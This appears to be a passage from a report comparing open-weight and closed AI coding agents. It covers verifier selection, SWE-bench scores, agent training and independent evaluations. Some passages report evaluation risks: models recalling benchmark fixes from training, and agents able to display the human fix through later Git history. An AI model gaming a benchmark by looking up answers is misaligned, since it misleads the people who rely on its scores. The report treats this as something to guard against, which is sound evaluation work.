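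Jain and colleagues combined the two verifiers by discarding the patches the judge rated lowest, ranking the rest by their test results, and breaking ties with the judge's score. This raised the result to 51.0%. Improving the checking also used computing power more efficiently than generating more patches. Going from 16 to 21 patches per issue raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the test-writing agent instead, which needs less computing power, raised it to 49.3%.

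Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied the combined method to a stronger agent, trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on about 4,500 tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of the possible gain that selection captured, calculated from the other scores.

| System | Attempts | Single attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect choice | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
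| R2E-Gym | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| DeepSWE | 16 | 42.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |

Most of the gain came early. DeepSWE had already reached 57.9% with eight attempts, so the next eight added only 1.1 points.

Closed models benefit from selection too. Jain and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 62.3% with tools and 70.3% with its best result from multiple attempts. This 8-point gain was about half of R2E-Gym's 16.6 points, so the gap between the two shrank from 27.9 points to 19.3. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different scaffolds and probably with different numbers of attempts. The closed model also had less room to improve.

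### The limit set by false positives

A later attempt may supply another correct patch if the verifier rejects one, but if the verifier accepts a wrong patch, the scaffold may submit it and stop. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) that these false positives limit accuracy no matter how many attempts are made.

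Iyengar's formula shows where the ceiling comes from. Let *t* be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct attempt and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *tp*, and accepted for any reason with probability *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the scaffold submits a random accepted attempt out of *N*, its chance of success is

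(*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The term in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The ratio *a*/*s* is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. It does not change with *N*, so it is the ceiling on the success rate. With *p* = 0.05, *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the verifier accepts on average 45 correct and 95 wrong patches per thousand attempts, so the ceiling is 45/140, or 32%.

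Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For some of those models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single answer from GPT-4o. With that verifier, such a model can't match GPT-4o no matter how many attempts it makes.

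The best number of attempts also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If submitting a faulty solution is assumed to do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that experiment. The model solves easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. If the harm is large enough, the best choice is to make no attempt.

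The argument is sound, but how high the ceiling is depends on the verifier. R2E-Gym's combined verifier scored about 7 points higher than either of its parts on the same patches. Stroebl and colleagues studied short problems with fixed, human-written tests, and they did not let the model revise a solution after it passed. They suspected that model-written tests would widen the gap, but did not check.

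Iyengar also finds that wrong answers from stronger models pass the verifier more often. This is compatible with their result because stronger models make fewer errors. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its errors pass, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and 10% of its errors pass. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, only 5% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 47% of the weak model's. For verifiers that produce scores, Iyengar attributes the higher pass rate of strong models' errors to the acceptance threshold, so testers may need to set it separately for each model.

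False positives matter less when the model makes few attempts. Iyengar proves that they lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the average share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. With ten attempts and a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, the loss is at most 10 percentage points. Adding more judges often helps little, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On one set of maths problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges.

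Iyengar proposes measuring these error rates on a small set of tasks with known answers, then calculating how to divide the budget between attempts and checking. In tests on maths, science and code, including results from 175 SWE-bench systems, this method came within 0.8 points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

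### Verifiers for agents in 2026

Newer work suggests that better verifiers can recover much of the gain that early ones missed. *SWE-World* (2026) gave three verifiers the same sets of eight attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent that scored 55.0% without a verifier. R2E-Gym's verifier raised the score to 59.4%, and one from OpenHands raised it to 59.6%. SWE-World's own verifier, which predicts a detailed test report before judging the patch, raised it to 68.2% without running any code.

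Some of that advantage may come from a better match between verifier and agent. Pan and colleagues found that their verifier stopped improving at about 22% when they trained it only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude, but reached about 27% when they added runs by the agent it would judge. A user who downloads a verifier built for a different agent may therefore get less than the published gain.

With a poor judge, more attempts can lower the result. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) simulated choosing among stored agent runs on 14 tasks. The best judge, which had refined instructions for judging, raised success from 22.9% with one run to 45.5% with ten. The same kind of judge without those instructions did best with five runs and then declined, as did majority voting. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, success ended slightly below the single-run result. Fourteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, but a decline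 would follow from the false-positive argument when wrong runs accumulate faster than the judge can reject them.

Judges often give nearly identical scores, which leaves little basis for ranking the candidates. In an example from *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), 139 of 180 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. *VeriHarness* (2026) has the verifier check an agent's claims against the actual files and environment. On long office-style tasks, this worked better than voting or judging the finished candidates. An agent with the same access but no checking procedure achieved only about half the gain. Using the evidence to revise the chosen result brought the average improvement over a single run to 6.2 points with one model and 6.4 with another.

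Checking an answer helps most when it is easier than finding one. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the open-weight GLM-4.5 scored 67.6% on a set of web research questions with a majority vote over eight runs. Adding a verifier raised the score only to 68.0%, because confirming an answer took about as much work as finding it.

Open weights also allow a selection method that users of closed models can't apply. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, record which experts were active near the end of each run and pick the run whose pattern is most similar to those of its neighbours. With 16 runs per task on SWE-bench Verified, this beat a random choice by 4 to 5 points on the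 tasks they call decidable, presumably those with both good and bad runs. Because the method picks a run that resembles others, it fails when most runs make the same mistake.

A scaffold can also spend the extra computation within one attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the turn limit for an open agent from 25 to 150 and reached 61.4% on SWE-bench Verified, though the score leveled off after about 125 turns. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) checks individual steps with a verifier trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the agent's first proposed action gets a low score, the scaffold generates alternatives and ranks them. This can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, whereas a verifier of finished runs can be used only after the agent has completed them all.

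### How many open attempts one closed attempt buys

In its cyber evaluation, AISI measured average costs of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. One closed attempt therefore costs as much as 44 open ones. If the open model has a 5% chance per attempt and a perfect verifier, at least one of the 44 succeeds about 90% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.90

If *p* is 0, no attempt succeeds. With a perfect verifier, the open model needs a success rate of only about 1.6% per attempt to match a closed model that succeeds half the time in one attempt.

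The next table applies Iyengar's formula to 44 attempts. Both imperfect verifiers accept 90% of correct attempts, but one accepts 1% of wrong attempts and the other accepts 10%.

| Chance per attempt | Perfect verifier | Accepts 1% of wrong attempts | Accepts 10% of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 27% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 76% | 32% |
| 0.20 | over 99% | 96% | 69% |

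The first column of results is realistic for tasks that involve finding a flag, and the other columns are closer to what happens when fixing software. On hard tasks, accepting even one in ten wrong patches removes most of the benefit of making many attempts.

These prices may not hold for harder tasks, because they come from tasks that both models solved every time, where 44 attempts would be unnecessary. Agents may work longer before they fail on harder tasks, which could make the cost ratio quite different. The ratio also varies between open models. AISI's figures for another pair were $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so the price of one Opus attempt buys only two GLM attempts. At *p* = 0.05, at least one of two attempts succeeds about 10% of the time.

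Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison on real software issues. Five DeepSeek attempts at each of the 300 tasks cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6%. One attempt per task cost $39 and solved 24.0% with GPT-4o, and cost $51 and solved 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The DeepSeek score again assumes that the best of the five patches is always chosen. If a verifier captured 55% of the gain, as R2E-Gym's did, DeepSeek would solve about 23%, less than either closed model but at a much lower price.

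Money saved on attempts can also pay for a second model. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) tested models on ten simulated penetration-testing scenarios. When Lebovic took the better result from DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1 on each scenario, the pair matched Claude Opus 4.7. One full round cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Opus. The pair had twice Opus's token budget per scenario, and Lebovic did not give Opus a second round.

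A second model adds little more than extra attempts by the first unless it succeeds where the first one fails, and pairs of models differ in how often this happens. In Lebovic's test, DeepSeek did worse than GLM overall but approached the scenarios differently. Iyengar found much more overlap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, whose success rates on maths problems had a correlation of 0.80.

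### Small models on local hardware

Someone who runs a model at home pays for electricity and equipment instead of a price per token. The first constraint is memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. It needs roughly as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model, but the machine still has to store all 35 billion. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up 70 gigabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits may lose some quality, but it reduces them to about 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

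Running an agent takes considerably more memory than storing the model's weights. OpenAI states that gpt-oss-20b requires only 16 gigabytes, but Mavrin argues that this is too little for coding agents, which often need a context of 128,000 tokens or more. The machine must either keep the intermediate results for that text in memory or recompute them at every turn. A model that runs well as a chatbot on a home computer may therefore be too large or too slow to work as an agent there.

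Models in this size range are no longer weak. Besides gpt-oss-20b and Devstral Small 2, Mavrin lists published SWE-bench Verified scores of 72.4% for Qwen3.5-27B and 59.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 31 billion parameters. Qwen3.5-27B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so it needs more computation than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

Repeated attempts on a home computer cost little but are slow. If one attempt takes 20 minutes, 44 in a row take almost 15 hours. Running them in parallel is faster, and the attempts can share one copy of the weights, but each needs its own memory for its conversation. The computer also has to run the verifier. R2E-Gym's judge has 14 billion parameters, which adds substantially to the load, while a 4-billion-parameter verifier like SWE-VERIFIER's is much easier to fit.

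In an August 2025 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Somala and Emberson estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Some later coding results are consistent with that. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.3% and Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model of November 2025, scored 76.8%, although the two scores cover different sets of tasks and leaked fixes may have inflated both. The delay could be longer for agents on home computers because agents need extra memory.

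## Scores that developers publish for open coding models

In May 2025, Mistral published a score of 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified for the first Devstral Small. Eleven months later, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, the equivalent of one task below the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that rise came from training models to work inside an agent loop. The scores are hard to compare because each developer chooses its own scaffold and budget, and the test has serious faults.

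### Eleven months on SWE-bench Verified

The table below pairs open-weight models with closed ones from about the same time. The Mistral scores come from Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 1.0* and AI Paper Delta's *Mistral releases Devstral2 and Mistral Vibe CLI*. The scores for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, come from *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* and Capital City Rock's *GLM-5 launch signals a new era in AI*. The last two rows are from DeepSeek's model card for V4 Pro. According to OpenAI, the best result was 74.9% in August 2025 and 80.9% in February 2026.

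| Date | Open-weight model | Score | Closed model | Score | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Devstral Small | 46.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 15.5 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 62.4% | GPT-5 | 74.9% | 12.5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.6 |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | 72.2% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 8.7 |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | 77.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 3.1 |
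| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 80.2% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 0.2 |

The gap shrinks in every row, but the first and last rows understate how far the open models trailed. The first compares Devstral with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already three months old when Devstral appeared. The last, from DeepSeek, leaves out Claude Mythos, which was 13 points ahead of V4 Pro. Mythos had reached 93.9% by May 2026, according to the website Theory Delta. V4 Pro's 0.2-point gap to Opus 4.6 is also far smaller than the standard error of a score near 80% on 500 tasks, which is about 1.8 points.

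Developers use different settings for these scores, and some publish more of them than others. *Devstral* (Rozière, Neubig and colleagues, 2025) describes its settings in full. The team ran the model in OpenHands with up to three attempts per task. The first attempts resolved 43.0% of the issues. Rerunning 191 of the tasks raised that to 45.8%, and a third round on 121 tasks raised it to 46.8%. Where a task had several patches, the scaffold gave priority to the later one, so the result is far below the 58.8% the team measured for pass@3.

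The turn limit affected the score more than the extra attempts did. Devstral resolved 36.8% of the issues with 30 turns per attempt and 46.8% with either 50 or 100. That 10-point difference is larger than the effect of most scaffold changes in the 2026 coding experiments.

DeepSeek's model card gives no scaffold, turn limit or number of attempts for V4 Pro. It does list scores by reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning text the model generates before acting. V4 Pro scored 73.6% with reasoning off and 80.6% at the maximum setting. The smaller V4-Flash scored 73.7% and 79.0% at the same settings, although it uses about a quarter as many parameters per token.

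An outside test can produce a very different number. CAISI measured 56.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, 15 points below Moonshot's own figure.

### How Devstral learned to work in OpenHands

Language models learn from enormous amounts of finished code. They see far fewer records of somebody searching a project, making an edit, reading a failed test and trying something else. Agent training supplies such records. For Devstral, Mistral worked with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, in four stages:

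1. The team ran an agent in OpenHands on tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection of software issues with working tests that Pan and colleagues built, and recorded its sessions.
2. Unit tests measured the quality of each final patch.
3. The team trained a 24-billion-parameter model, based on Mistral Small 3, on a large set of sessions that passed a loose filter, and then only on those that passed the strictest one.
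4. The trained model made new attempts, and the team used these to train it further with policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning.

In the third stage, the model learns to predict the next step of a recorded session. It therefore picks up general habits, such as reading a file before changing it, as well as the commands and formats of OpenHands. In the All Hands AI launch post, Wang and Neubig describe Devstral as trained to be compatible with OpenHands.

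Rozière and colleagues also compared Devstral with other open-weight models in OpenHands, under the same rules for repeated attempts. Devstral scored higher than Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3, which are about 10 and 28 times larger. Since the scaffold was the same, the difference comes from the models, though Devstral had an advantage because it had been trained in that scaffold. The comparison with closed models is less controlled because each ran in its own developer's scaffold. Mistral's model card lists two small closed models, GPT-4.1-mini at 23.6% and Claude 3.5 Haiku at 40.6%.

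Two months later, an updated version of the same size reached 53.6%, according to Mistral AI's *Devstral Small 2507*. Rozière and colleagues had improved the filtering of sessions and added made-up scaffolds to the training data, with tool calls in two formats, so that the model would work in scaffolds other than OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues later showed that a fine-tuned model can do very badly in an unfamiliar scaffold. The 53.6% was again measured in OpenHands, so it can't show whether the more varied training data helped in other scaffolds.

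### Reinforcement learning in executable repositories

A model that only imitates recorded sessions depends on their quality. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. Much of the work is preparing the executable repositories that this training needs. These are copies of software projects with everything installed, so that an agent can run the code and a program can score the result.

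DeepSeek's card names GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the method for V4. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training program then compares each attempt with its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

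Training raises the probability of the steps in attempts with a positive *A* and lowers it for those with a negative *A*. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need many tasks that the model can solve some of the time, and the tasks have to get harder as the model improves.

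DeepSeek used recorded examples and GRPO to train specialist models for different fields. It then combined their skills through distillation, training a single model to reproduce the specialists' behavior.

Some 2026 updates give an idea of how much this later training can add. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model card, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, because both models have the same base. DeepSeek kept V4-Flash's structure in the July version. The October version of V4.1-Flash differs from the September one only in its weights, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

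| Update | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, preview → July | DeepSWE | 7.3% | 54.4% |
| V4-Flash, preview → July | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 61.8% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| V4.1-Flash, September → October | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 31.2% | 42.3% |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. DeepSWE here is a benchmark unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE's tasks as adding features to software, with more code to write and harder problems to diagnose than in SWE-bench.

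Gains of 20 to 47 points are larger than almost anything the scaffold experiments found once a model and its scaffold worked together properly. They may overstate the general improvement, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the tests. The further training that turned Moonshot's Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro evidently improved the model's work as an agent much more than its knowledge. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 59% to 61% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

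Security skill rose along with coding skill. Z.ai writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 security tasks, its model card lists 29 successes for GLM-5.2 and 105 for GLM-5.3 with a two-hour limit. With six hours, the totals were 39 and 130. Tripling the time added 25 successes for GLM-5.3, while the new training added 76 at the two-hour limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners.

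### Skill that has moved into the weights

Agent training teaches a model to edit files safely without special commands like SWE-agent's, so people who download the model get a skill that programmers once built into the scaffold.

Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scores 67.5% on DeepSWE in Kimi Code, the company's own scaffold, and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent. On one of Moonshot's internal coding tests, the model scored slightly higher in Claude Code (73.7%) than in Kimi Code (72.9%), even though the model card recommends Kimi Code.

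This doesn't make the loop dispensable. A model trained to run tests still needs something to run them. The two kinds of progress are hard to separate because each makes the other more valuable, as these invented scores show:

| | Single written answer | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 5% | 15% |
| After agent training | 8% | 70% |

The score rises by 65 points from the top left cell (old weights without the loop) to the bottom right (new weights with the loop). The loop adds 10 points with the old weights and 62 with the new ones. Training adds 3 points without the loop and 55 with it. Neither accounts for a fixed share of the total, because 52 of the 65 points appear only when both are present. How much a scaffold adds to an open-weight model therefore depends on the model's weights.

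Someone who downloaded a model with the old weights could not reach 70% by installing a better scaffold. They would need newer weights or would have to train the model further themselves, which open weights allow. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in this way.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task, for example, fails any fix that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the issue. In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests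 checked for behavior that the issue did not specify.

That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. Mythos scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. A model can do that by guessing well what the maintainers wanted, or by remembering what they did. If no model could pass the faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the near-tie between open and closed models just below that, at 80% to 81%, would be little evidence of which model is better.

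OpenAI's second reason was that models remembered some of the tasks. The issues and their fixes have been public for years, and developers train models on public code. To test recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, using different prompts. Each model reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number. The tests for another task required a parameter that the issue did not clearly request, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes while solving the task.

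OpenAI's audit did not test any open-weight models. These models are trained on the same public code, so they have probably memorized some fixes too, but the audit can't show whether memorization raised their scores more or less than those of closed models.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, which still gives its earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors. OpenAI's audit, which covered only about a quarter of the tasks, implies a higher error rate.

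Epoch AI also guards against a third way for an agent to find the answer. The projects use Git, a program that records every change to the code, and a copy of a project can include changes made after the issue, among them the human fix. An agent with a shell can display that fix with an ordinary Git command, even without internet access. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history later than the issue before the agent starts. Rozière and colleagues mention switching off web browsing for Devstral but do not mention removing later history, and DeepSeek's card for V4 Pro describes no precautions. A reader therefore cannot rule out from the published scores that either model looked up fixes, though these omissions are not evidence that either did.

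A patch may pass the tests without cheating and still not be usable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed patches written by Claude models and GPT-5, along with the original human fixes. Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that pass the tests.

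### The move to newer tests

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, according to Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*. When OpenAI tested whether models could recall the fixes, they recalled fewer than for Verified and never a complete one. Open models also scored close to closed ones on SWE-bench Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's model card lists the open models Kimi K2.6 at 58.6% and V4 Pro at 55.4%, and the closed models GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.3%.

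On DeepSWE, the preview version of V4 Pro scored 12.8%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.0%. V4 Pro had matched the older Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the 45-point gap comes from the comparison with a newer Claude model. Still, a gap this large suggests that V4 Pro's parity on short bug fixes did not extend to longer work.

Developers can also stop reporting a test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, observe that company posts highlighting selected benchmarks now largely define the state of the art. The model cards for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 list neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro, although Z.ai had reported 62.1% on Pro for GLM-5.2 (SemiAnalysis, *GLM-5.2*). Faults in the older tests may justify the change, but it interrupts the series of comparable scores.

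The next table shows scores that developers published in July and August 2026. The closed models' scores come from the open models' model cards, mainly the one from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Model | Weights | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | open | 88.3% | 67.5% | not listed |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 88.2% | 66.9% | not listed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | open (see below) | 86.6% | 56.6% | 67.7% |
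| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 84.6% or 88.0% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 88.8% | 73.0% | 64.6% |

All five models scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, the best result for an open-weight model in Z.ai's comparison, while two closed models scored more than 5 points higher, at 33.7% and 34.6%. The size of the gap therefore depends on the test used.

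Claude Fable 5 has two scores because Moonshot and Z.ai list 88.0% on their model cards, while Qwen lists 84.6%. Moonshot and Qwen both credit Artificial Analysis, and Qwen's figure is identical to the one it gives for Claude Opus 4.8, so it may be a copying error. Qwen3.8-Max is 2.0 points ahead of Fable 5 if Qwen's figure is correct, and 1.4 points behind if the other is.

Qwen's scores are also for Qwen3.8-Max, the version Alibaba runs as a service. The downloadable model lacks some of its features, including built-in tools and a default context window of a million tokens. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected tasks it considered faulty and tested every model on the corrected set. Comparisons within its table are therefore fair, but the scores are hard to compare with anyone else's. Repairs may affect scores a great deal, since GLM-5.3 solved about 96% of Dan and colleagues' repaired tasks.

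### Different scaffolds and refused tasks

The cards rarely test all the models in the same scaffold. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in Kimi Code and gave each rival its best published score in any scaffold. Claude Fable 5's score came from Terminus 2, GPT-5.6 Sol's from Codex and GLM-5.2's from Claude Code. This is generous to the rivals and useful for comparing the best available systems, but it can't show what the scaffolds contributed.

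By mid-2026, Z.ai and Qwen were both reporting scores for their open-weight models running in Claude Code, a product of Anthropic, whose own models are closed. For an earlier Qwen series, Alibaba Cloud lists an internal scaffold with a shell and file editing. Differences between the published scores of two Qwen generations may therefore reflect a change of scaffold as well as a change of weights.

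Safeguards on the closed models complicate the comparison further. On one of Moonshot's internal coding tests, which includes security tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one of the 80 tasks and produced 13 "fallbacks", in which the service apparently passes the request to another model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding projects, 35% of the tasks triggered fallbacks for Fable 5, which scored 35.0% against Kimi K3's 42.0%. Moonshot acknowledges that the fallbacks may have lowered Fable 5's score. Such results show what a customer gets from the service, but they are a poor measure of the gap between the underlying models, particularly in security work, where refusals are most likely.

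### Scores from September and October 2026

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September, scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The V4 Pro preview, released five months earlier, scored 12.8%. DeepSeek used its own scaffold in a "minimal" mode with a context window of a million tokens, according to DeepInfra's copy of the model card.

The near-tie again depended on the test. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that V4.1-Flash scored 20.3% on ProgramBench, another software benchmark, while Opus 5 scored 37.0%. It also reports that V4.1-Flash trailed its American rivals on Terminal-Bench 3.0.

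In late October, Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, between Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Artificial Analysis's score of 67% for the same model supports Moonshot's figure. On SWE-Marathon, Moonshot reported 51.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 42.5% for Astra. At the time, the model was available only through Moonshot's own service, and Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 4 November.

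Kimi K3.1 Pro's one very large deficit in these results is on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific computing. It scored 38.1%, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for Astra. The tasks require an agent to run commands and correct its mistakes, which Kimi K3.1 Pro does well on the general version of the test. The gap of 25 to 30 points is therefore more likely due to weaker scientific knowledge, or a lack of similar tasks in training, than to anything a better scaffold could fix.

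## Independent tests of open and closed models under the same conditions

Open-weight models usually look weaker when independent testers run them in the same agent loop and with the same budget as closed models. They stay close to closed models on short software fixes but fall far behind on longer coding work and multi-stage security tasks. In the government tests of 2026, the strongest open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to eight months earlier.

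### A public coding test and a private one

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, using cloud GPUs and the settings that DeepSeek recommends. For agent tasks, it ran every model in ReAct, the simple loop that METR also used. Each model could spend 500,000 "weighted tokens" on a SWE-bench Verified task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

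Total input includes the history that the scaffold resends at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 400 of them written by the model. The agent has used about 164,000 weighted tokens after 100 turns and about 528,000 after 200, which is over the limit. Doubling the number of turns more than triples the weighted tokens used, so a model that works in many small steps reaches the limit sooner than one that takes a few large ones.

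CAISI also built its own coding test, PortBench, and keeps the tasks private. The agent receives a working command-line tool and has to rewrite it in a different programming language. The score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes, so an incomplete port earns partial credit. The budget is 1 million weighted tokens. This table combines the results from CAISI's two reports.

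| Model | Weights | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 73% | 41% | 32 |

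V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one. The standard errors on PortBench are about 5 points for V4 Pro and 3 for GPT-5.5, so chance can't explain the 34-point gap.

V4 Pro's score may drop because the model saw the public tasks or their fixes in training, which would raise its score on SWE-bench Verified only. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, shows almost the same drop, and Opus 4.8 loses 26 points, so memorization would have to be about as common in those models to explain the pattern.

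The tests also differ in how well they separate strong models from weaker ones. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small, and faulty tests make high scores unreliable, so the scores bunch together. Rewriting a whole program takes longer and gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. V4 Pro may just handle short fixes well and long projects less well, as GPT-5.4 mini does.

The test conditions could also contribute to the gap. A model that needs more steps may hit PortBench's token limit before it finishes, and some models may work better with ReAct's tools than others. Rerunning PortBench with a higher token limit and with a second scaffold would show how much of the gap these conditions cause.

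### New issues from GitHub

The leaderboard SWE-rebench (2026) helps separate memorization from the other explanations. It uses the same kind of tasks as SWE-bench but regularly collects new issues from GitHub, and a model released before an issue appeared cannot have memorized its fix. It marks a result as possibly contaminated if the task is older than the model. The February 2026 set has 57 tasks from 46 projects.

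The next table compares those results with the scores that developers published for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Weights | Published score | SWE-rebench | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 80.8% | 65.3% | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | open | 77.8% | 62.8% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 71.3% | 57.4% | 13.9 |
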